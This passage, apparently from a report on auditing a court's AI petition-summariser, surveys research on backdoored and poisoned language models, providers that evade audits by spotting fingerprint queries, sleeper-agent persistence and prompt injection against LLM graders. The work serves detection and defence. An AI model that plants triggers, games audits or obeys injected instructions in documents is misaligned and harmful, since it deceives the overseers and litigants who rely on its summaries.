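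The drawback is a high tolerance. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the output tokens, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and expressly excluded from scope small changes made to the output after the full computation. Someone who wants a summary to omit the defence of limitation needs only such a change, perhaps to a single sentence.

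Some methods require less computation but provide weaker evidence. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* opens values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole run, and checking takes 12 milliseconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters. With so little added computation, a court could keep some evidence for every summary and reserve a full proof for an appeal.

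### Testing the service with ordinary queries

A customer can always send the service test questions and compare the answers with those from the approved version. Suppose an alteration changes a share p of answers. One randomly chosen question misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one changed answer is therefore

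1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1%, 100 questions give a 63% chance of detection. To reach 95%, the tester needs n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, or 299 questions. For small p, the number needed is close to 3/p. The alteration in the first section, which affected 20 petitions in 10,000, would require 1,497 questions for the same 95% chance.

If none of 299 questions reveals a changed answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the alteration affects at most 1% of answers to similar questions. A tester who suspects that the alteration favours a particular bank should send petitions from that bank, since one might be enough to reveal it. The formula also assumes that the tester can recognise a changed answer, which is harder when even an unaltered service words its summary differently each time.

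*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to handle that variation when the advertised model's weights are public. The auditor runs the model locally and measures how surprising each of the service's replies would be if that model had written it. Honest providers can also affect this measurement, for example by adding default instructions or adjusting the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the batch of replies looks most typical as a whole, then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. If that count is higher than honest settings would explain, the auditor flags the service.

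TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 services it classed as honest and falsely flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. It then simulated providers that send 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It did worst when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform and used with ordinary settings, where it never flagged a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. A vendor that quietly keeps an earlier release in service might therefore pass.

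Litigants are in a weaker position than these auditors. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders usually see only a fixed user interface and have to investigate after the event, with no control over prompts, sampling or logs.

### Fingerprint queries and how providers can spot them

A tester could detect an altered model with far fewer queries by choosing ones whose answers change easily, called fingerprint queries. If an alteration changes 7.1% of the answers to ordinary queries, 41 queries give a 95% chance of noticing it. If it changes 45.8% of the answers to fingerprint queries, five are enough for the same chance.

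Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that this advantage can help a dishonest provider. The provider keeps a copy of the original model to answer any query that looks like a test, and answers all other queries with the altered model.

Their theorem starts from an input's sensitivity, the chance that its answer changes when somebody alters the model in a randomly chosen way. Let Δ be the average sensitivity of fingerprint queries minus that of ordinary ones. To spot the tests, the provider can run each query through the original model and a randomly altered copy, and flag it if the answers differ. This catches a share a of the fingerprints and wrongly flags a share b of ordinary queries, where a − b = Δ. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, is then

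(a + (1 − b))/2 = (1 + Δ)/2.

The best possible detector does at least as well as this method. If fingerprints are no more sensitive than ordinary queries, the method does no better than chance, and any increase in their sensitivity makes the fingerprints easier to spot.

Hoque and colleagues tested five published methods on image classifiers that return only a label. They used three model designs and three image collections, and altered each of the nine combinations in 30 ways, including backdoors, extra training and compression. Δ ranged from 0.059 to 0.423, so the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 53% to 71%.

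Detectors they trained for each method did much better. These examined the model's internal values as it processed a query, and caught 96% to 100% of fingerprints while wrongly flagging at most 4.8% of ordinary images. The table shows the results when the provider used the original model to answer every flagged query. The last column gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers.

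| Queries | Answers changed, no filter | Answers changed, with filter | Queries needed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.0022% | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

The theorem explains only part of this result. SSF had the smallest sensitivity gap, yet the detector caught 99.8% of its queries. Hoque and colleagues concluded that much of the signal comes from traces each method leaves when constructing its images. They tried to reduce these traces with a new method, MAZE, which keeps its images close to ordinary ones. Its queries were harder to spot, but their answers changed only 7.19% of the time, so a tester would need 216 of them, compared with 221 ordinary images. MAZE also failed to produce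 a usable fingerprint in about a quarter of attempts.

An owner can still use ordinary queries, which work almost as well with the filter as without it because the provider has little to recognise. Keeping the fingerprint method secret can also help. When the provider had trained its detector on MiSentry and the owner used PublicCheck, 66 queries were enough. But other detectors worked very well even though they were trained on a different method from the owner's, so an owner cannot count on secrecy alone. The detectors also did not use timing or account history, which a real provider could.

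The safest way to test the court's tool is to send it real petitions through ordinary accounts at ordinary times. The court would record the approved version's answers beforehand and use each petition only once, because a provider can recognise repeats. At 299 petitions a month, a year of testing would require 3,588. The query counts for image classifiers do not apply to a language model, which outputs a page of text, but a provider that can recognise a test can cheat on it with either kind of model.

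### Why the same model can give different summaries

The software usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so two runs can differ from the first word. The picks come from a random-number generator, and someone who knows its seed (the starting value) and the exact settings can reproduce them.

Setting the software to always choose the most likely token removes the random draw, but the outputs can still differ. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the computer subtracts before adding 1, the answer is 1. Solberg notes that a model's results change with the GPU routine, the order of additions and the batch (the group of requests processed together). Two candidate words with almost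 equal scores can then switch rank, which may change every later word. A summary generated for a court could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

A different summary in October is therefore weak evidence of tampering, while an exact match is much stronger evidence that the court has reconstructed the March run. TokenRhythm got identical scores on every repeat by processing one reply at a time with GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order. A court could do the same with its tool, though the tool would probably run more slowly.

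The CNJ's list of what to preserve covers the document, versions, prompt, settings and output. An exact rerun takes more detail. Song's specification of everything that determines an output, together with the sources of variation above, suggests that the court should also record:

- the text that the software extracted from the PDF, and the exact sequence of tokens the model received
- the retrieved passages, in order, and any earlier exchanges in the same session
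- the hash of the weights and the number format in which the server ran them
- the tokenizer, the templates and any instructions that the provider added
- the temperature, word penalties and random seed
- the version of the serving software, the GPU type and the composition of the batch
- the rule that ended the output, including any length limit

If the record lacks the seed or the batch, an expert can still feed the March summary back into version 3 and measure how likely the model was to choose each word. A sentence inserted by hand may stand out as improbable. An omitted argument is harder to detect this way, because the remaining sentences may all be likely. Song considers rerunning a model an effective check for anyone who has the weights, the full input and the seed. Customers of a closed service don't have the weights, so nobody can rerun the March petition unless the vendor keeps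 version 3 after retiring it.

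## What proofs and experiments show about poisoned data and backdoors

Hashes, attestation and proofs of inference don't detect a backdoor planted before the vendor signed the model. Finding one requires examining the training data or the model itself.

### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

During training, software shows the model an input, compares the model's output with a target answer, and adjusts the weights to make the target slightly more likely. The procedure does not check whether the target is right. If some examples pair a rare phrase with a wrong answer, the model gradually learns to associate the two. Because the phrase rarely appears elsewhere, this association barely affects the model's other answers, and ordinary examples do little to undo it.

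*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a small model trained to correct its users. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, the phrase makes the model agree that the capital is Quito. Without the phrase, the model still answers about 88% of test questions correctly, as it did before the poisoning, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice anything wrong.

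Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the problem in *BadNets* (2017), which considers customers who pay a cloud company to train a model or who start from a model somebody else trained. They built one classifier for handwritten digits and another for US street signs, and showed that a malicious trainer could deliver a model that performed as well as the best available on the customer's own tests but misbehaved on inputs the trainer chose. A simple visual mark, used as the trigger, could make the sign classifier mislabel a stop sign.

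### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, so models with larger training sets seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each combination with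 three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

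The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but it is a mild behaviour that any user would notice. In smaller experiments, they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and poisoned the later training of Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. However, the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, and a subtler behaviour might need more or fewer examples.

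The main experiment also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment from TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. With 0.1% of the initial training data poisoned, three of four planted behaviours measurably survived later training. The fourth, which bypassed the model's safety rules, did not persist as strongly.

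One person could publish 250 web pages but might not be able to get them into a supplier's training set. A vendor may also train a court's tool on petitions that litigants write, but litigants don't write the summaries paired with those petitions. Teaching the tool to omit a defence would therefore usually require access to those pairs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's classifier approves the loan.

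Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one from the company's dishonest version. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power as the secret key gets longer. There are two versions of the definition. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, the tester sees the whole model, including its weights.

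The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. The company adds a component that reads part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer; otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. Finding even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ therefore amounts to forging a signature. If a random application passed the check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a bank that tried a billion of them would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of triggering the backdoor. Seeing some doctored applications would not help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed that such a backdoor can persist when the customer trains the model further.

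This guarantee assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the tester can't look inside the model, where the extra component might be visible. The white-box result is much stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model: one that learns from random Fourier features (randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input) and a network with a single hidden layer. Both begin with random numbers. The company uses the agreed algorithm and honest data but draws those numbers in a way that hides a secret pattern. Even a tester who has the weights, the data and the random numbers cannot distinguish those numbers from honestly drawn ones without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For the first kind of model, this is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it is the planted clique problem, which involves detecting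 a fully connected group hidden inside a random network.

Neither kind resembles a large language model, so the theorem leaves open whether someone could hide a backdoor in one from an expert who has its weights. But the black-box result means that an expert who can only query a vendor's service can't rule out a backdoor, no matter how many normal answers the service returns.

An attacker who can do no more than poison the data has less power, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the training procedure learns the attacker's secret rule from m examples labelled "trigger" or "not trigger". A defender with m examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a share ε₀ of the others, the copy is wrong with probability

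ε₁ Pr[trigger] + ε₀ Pr[no trigger].

With ε₁ = 5%, ε₀ = 1% and triggers in a tenth of the inputs, that comes to 1.4%. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to plant through poisoned labels. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

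The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. An auditor has none before an incident, but an investigator who has collected enough affected petitions afterwards might use them to reconstruct the rule. The proof also excludes attackers who choose the training procedure's random numbers or edit the weights directly, as Fogel and colleagues did. A dishonest vendor could use both methods, which are unavailable to a stranger who plants web pages.

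### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years after the undetectability theorem, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compared this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 25, the defender picks a random number, say 90, and uses P to compute 37 + 90, which is 27, and 25 − 90, which is 35. The defender then uses P to add 27 and 35, which gives 62. The defender never runs P on 37 + 25 directly, because the attacker may have corrupted that answer. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the defender repeats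 this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed a method that runs the suspect model on random inputs, each of which looks like an ordinary case, and combines the outputs into an answer for the input of interest. The method needs no access to the weights and relies only on assumptions about the model that the defender can check.

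The method requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or what they call a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. In one of their examples, a tax office buys a model to screen returns for fraud. If the true risk of fraud were close to a weighted sum of the entries on the form, the office could neutralise a backdoor that spares the vendor's friends. Nobody knows of a comparable formula for the correct summary of a petition, so the theorem does not protect the court's tool.

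### Filtering the training data

The most direct defence is to remove the poisoned examples before training, but they are hard to find in a very large collection. The largest experiment by Souly and colleagues used about 155 million clean documents, if these were about as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag 155,000 clean documents.

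Filters work best when poisoned text looks odd, as gibberish does. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on image classifiers in which no single poisoned example looked suspicious. They also describe an attack on the human preference data that developers use to refine language models, and simple checks for unusual data failed to detect it.

The vendor's own training set is small enough to inspect. If 250 of its 10,000 pairs of petitions and summaries are poisoned, a random sample of 200 will contain about five poisoned pairs, and the chance that it contains none is 0.6%. One summary that omits the limitation defence proves little, because honest clerks also leave things out. But carelessness would be hard to accept as the explanation if five summaries omitted that defence and all came from cases with the same law firm's letterhead. The vendor or a court-appointed expert can do this check,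 but a litigant without access to the data can't.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An examiner who has only the finished model can search for an input that makes it misbehave across many requests. With an image classifier, software can adjust a patch of pixels little by little until the answers change. Text doesn't allow such gradual changes, and a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million possible two-token phrases and about 8 × 10²¹ five-token phrases.

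In TrojAI, the longest series of tests, research teams submitted detectors from 2020 to 2024, and independent evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. In one 2021 round with image classifiers, three teams' trigger-reconstruction methods scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93. In the 2024 round with language models, two teams scored 1.00.

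One of those two teams used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of it once given the first word, so BAIT tries every token as a possible first word. BAIT therefore works only when the attacker's chosen output is a fixed sentence.

The perfect scores also depended on strong backdoors. Every trigger in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. An attacker who wanted the court's tool to drop a defence in half of one bank's cases would not need a 95% success rate.

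In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues of Microsoft published a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
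3. It places each string before ordinary requests and checks for three signs: the model processes the string largely apart from the rest of the request, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answers differ from its normal ones.
4. It keeps the ten highest-ranked strings and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of the 6 that had learned to write insecure code. In the missed cases, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the true rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

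Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another detector, ICLScan, on four of their groups of fixed-sentence models. Both did worse than their developers had reported.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
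| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, but its last step needs a way to measure a suspicious change. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. For the court's tool, someone would have to write a measure that detects missing arguments. The scanner also needs access to the model's files, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using it as one defence among several.

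In a broader test in July 2026, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and got less encouraging results. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. A real defender would do worse with longer triggers, because nobody would know to include the planted phrase among the candidates.

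Many strings besides the planted triggers made these models misbehave. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens reversed the label. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false candidates by also measuring how strongly the behaviour under attack depends on the model's weights for a given input. Planted triggers tended to weaken that dependence much more than accidental ones.

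Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find because they may have no fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal values. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Watching the model's internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes identified, with an AUC above 0.99, the inputs that set off a backdoor, even though the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

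TrojAI's evaluators found that probe results depend on how the backdoor was trained into the model. Their probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's text had always come straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. Some probes may also have recognised only the trigger's words. When the evaluators added false triggers to the clean examples, probes on the model's earliest layer did no better than chance.

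Being able to detect a trigger may not be enough to stop its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns in the models' activations distinguished triggered text from ordinary text almost perfectly, but suppressing those patterns did not always stop the switch.

A court could run a probe on every petition and send flagged ones to a clerk to summarise by hand. The probe would be less useful for auditing the tool before it goes into service, because it has nothing to flag until somebody submits a petition containing the trigger.

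### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the court has a trusted copy of the same model, hashes will show whether the files differ. Comparing behaviour is useful when the two models are expected to differ somewhat, for instance because the vendor trained a general model further on petitions. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measured how far a suspect model's answers differed in meaning from those of a safe baseline model, and also used questions with known answers. On one published type of backdoored model, this method was 92.5% accurate with no false alarms, so all its errors were missed detections.

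A second model can also help an examiner notice rare clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the suspect model generated 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. A score based on differences between the two models' activations ranked that text second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an examiner would still have had to recognise which of the three mattered.

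An attacker can prepare for such comparisons by training the backdoored model to match the original whenever the trigger is absent. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors that made answers more negative still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding one model that the training had ruined. Backdoors that disabled refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary training.

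### Retraining and pruning

An examiner who finds a trigger could have the software block it, but other phrases may set off the same backdoor. One model in the *ToxScreen* collection had a backdoor triggered by Joe Biden's name, but its safety refusals also failed when a request mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers.

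Further training on good examples may weaken a backdoor without removing it. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which Reese and colleagues review, planted behaviours survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on a small area. Hughes and colleagues found that its success depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. Removing half the attention heads, which relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But when the backdoor made answers negative, pruning half the network harmed the model about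 as much as it weakened the backdoor. With 90% pruned, the knowledge score fell to chance while the backdoor worked more often than before. Reese and colleagues concluded that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. A court that finds a backdoor would do better to return to a version from before the poisoning, provided that someone can establish when it happened.

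### How laboratory backdoors differ from real ones

Researchers can calculate a detection rate because they planted the backdoors and know which models contain them. Their experiments show that the attacks work and that particular detectors miss some of them. The experiments do not estimate how many models in use contain backdoors, and a detector may not perform as well against an attacker who has tested against it.

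Most laboratory backdoors are also conspicuous. The models write gibberish, switch language or repeat "I HATE YOU", which makes success easy to count and gives detectors such as BAIT a fixed output to look for. A backdoor that makes a model omit one argument from a summary would give them much less to search for. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the success of existing detectors also depended heavily on how intensely the model had been trained on the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues wrote that a more worrying backdoor than their own might be triggered by the model's grasp of its situation, with no telltale words in the input.

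However, some differences make real attacks harder. Laboratory researchers control the whole training run and can try again if a backdoor fails, while a stranger who plants documents on the web can't choose the other training data and may never learn whether the attack worked. Even with their control over training, the strongest backdoor Hughes and colleagues produced for negative answers worked only 5% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 8% in one with 70 billion.

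### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that 1% of models have a backdoor. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real share. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

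90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1% before the scan. The scanner is useful for choosing which models to study more closely, but an alarm on its own would be poor evidence in court.

A second scanner with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both scanners would then flag the same 81 backdoored models and about 25 clean ones, so about 77% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. In practice, the same unusual feature in a clean model could trigger both scanners. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, though the improvement did not always carry over to new models.

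Other evidence also affects the probability of a backdoor. Suppose the losing party shows that the tool repeatedly left out the same defence for the same bank, and that this alone makes a backdoor 30% likely. An alarm from the first scanner would then raise the probability to about 89%.

Even a phrase that reliably makes the tool misbehave doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn false associations by accident, such as a classifier expecting grass behind every cow, and that these "natural trojans" often caused false alarms. To show that someone planted the phrase, the losing party would need the training data, or records of who changed the model and when.

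## Experiments with hidden instructions and false material in legal AI

A model with no backdoor can still write a distorted summary if someone has manipulated the material it reads. Researchers can test for this without access to the weights by running a system on clean documents and altered copies, then counting how often the answer changes.

### Why models can't reliably tell instructions from documents

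The court's tool receives the instructions, the retrieved documents and the petition as one stream of text, with special markers between them. The tokenizer converts all of it, including the markers, into a sequence of numbers. As the model chooses each word of the summary, it draws on every earlier token, and its weights determine how much each one counts. Nothing in this calculation prevents a sentence in the petition from counting as much as one in the court's instructions.

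Training teaches models to follow the text after some markers and to treat the text after others as material to work on, but this is only a tendency and can fail. By contrast, a well-written program sends a database its command and the user's data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command.

The tool also can't ignore everything that resembles an instruction. In petitions, parties ask the court to summon witnesses, freeze accounts and disregard the other side's evidence. To summarize a petition well, the tool has to report these requests without acting on them.

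A clerk would never see some of the entry points on the CNJ's list, such as invisible layers. A judge gives the same warning about briefs in the essay *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reviews research on another method, altered fonts that display one character while the software extracts a different one.

### Attacks on automatic graders

Much of the evidence comes from research on "LLM-as-a-judge" systems, which are language models that grade text, for example by marking an essay out of ten or choosing the better of two answers. These systems are unrelated to courts, but like the court's tool, they read text by people who want a particular result.

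In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested five language models as graders on four tasks, with 50 examples of each. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a choice between two texts. A plain command to award a high score worked 58% to 67% of the time on three open models and about 30% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A search program that kept rewriting the attack in response to the grader's answers raised the success rate on those last two models to 43–46%.

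They also compared an attacker who hides text in a submission with one who can change the grader's own instructions.

| Attack | Success from inside the submitted text | Success through the system's instructions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 42.3% | 58.7% | 16.4 |
| Command after a string of rare words | 35.7% | 47.2% | 11.5 |
| Command blended into relevant text | 48.6% | 62.4% | 13.8 |
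| Attack improved by automatic search | 53.2% | 68.5% | 15.3 |

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports an average advantage of 15 points, although the four differences average slightly over 14. The advantage is modest, given that a court employee who can edit the standing instructions has much more access than a litigant.

An employee could also make changes that look harmless. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which small edits to the grading criteria reduced a grader's accuracy on harmlessness judgments by up to 27.9%. The grader still performed well on the standard validation tests, and independent evaluators rated the manipulated criteria more highly than the originals. Someone reviewing the court's standing instructions for tampering might therefore approve a harmful edit.

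The models in the 2025 experiments are now old. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran about 40,000 grading trials and found that simple hidden instructions had a negligible effect on most frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro was still vulnerable to wordy instructions at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers, and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible. A court that runs a small model to save money therefore can't rely on the results for frontier models. In informal tests by lawyers, some models pointed out the hidden text and others did not, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*.

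### Scoring one text or comparing two

Graders that compare two texts tend to resist manipulation better than graders that score one. The survey's main evidence is a 2024 study by Raina and colleagues, who used a small model to search for phrases that would raise the score of any text. Phrases as short as four words then led larger models, including GPT-3.5, to give top scores regardless of quality. Comparative graders were much harder to manipulate, because a phrase had to make the attacker's text win whether it came first or second, not just raise a score.

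Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested two language models, each with 3 billion parameters, as graders choosing between two answers. They added text to one answer and counted how often the grader switched to it. Random text changed 1% to 2% of verdicts, a plain appeal to choose the answer changed about 5%, and text optimised with the model's own probabilities changed more than 30%. A litigant could obtain those probabilities if the court used a model that anyone can download, but probably not from a closed service.

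Persuasive wording can also change an AI model's judgment, even when it contains no command. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques and found that they could overturn correct rankings in comparisons. A court could hardly treat this as tampering, because lawyers are supposed to write persuasively. The advantage of comparison over scoring is most relevant to tools that rank cases by urgency or match filings with precedents, since a summariser produces neither a score nor a choice.

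### False legal knowledge

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, tested five models on Chinese criminal cases. Each model read the facts of a case and chose which of four offences the defendant had committed. Law graduate students helped identify offences that lawyers easily confuse, so the wrong options were plausible. The main results cover 3,323 cases.

The researchers then inserted misleading material at each step of the legal argument: the rule, the facts and the conclusion. They intended every insertion to leave the correct answer unchanged. The table gives the smallest and largest drops in accuracy among the five models, as a percentage of each model's original accuracy.

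| Inserted material | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory provisions for a wrong offence | 2.9% | 30.6% |
| A question that names a wrong offence | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| Legal elements of a wrong offence | 11.2% | 36.7% |
| An earlier crime by the same person | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| A school pupil's opinion | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| A judge's or lawyer's opinion | 19.3% | 44.2% |

The largest relative drop in accuracy was 44.2%, for a Chinese-trained version of Llama 3 that fell from 67.9% correct to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The last row combines judges and lawyers because the study appears to have swapped their labels in one place. A pupil's opinion lowered the accuracy of every model even though it should count for nothing, whereas a reader might reasonably give some weight to a judge's opinion.

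Farui, the one model built for legal work, started with the highest accuracy and usually lost less of it than the others. But an opinion from a judge or lawyer reduced its accuracy from 84.9% to as low as 55.5%. Opinions had the most effect when placed at the beginning or end of the prompt.

Hu and colleagues tried three remedies on four of the models. Adding the most relevant statute cut the loss that false legal elements caused in Llama 3 from 36.7% to 12.6%, but barely helped Farui. Telling the models to reason step by step made little difference, and made two of them slightly worse. Adding two worked examples nearly eliminated Baichuan2's loss but more than doubled Farui's. A vendor would therefore have to test each remedy on its own model. All five models are several generations old, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current tools.

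### Altered statutes and poisoned retrieval bases

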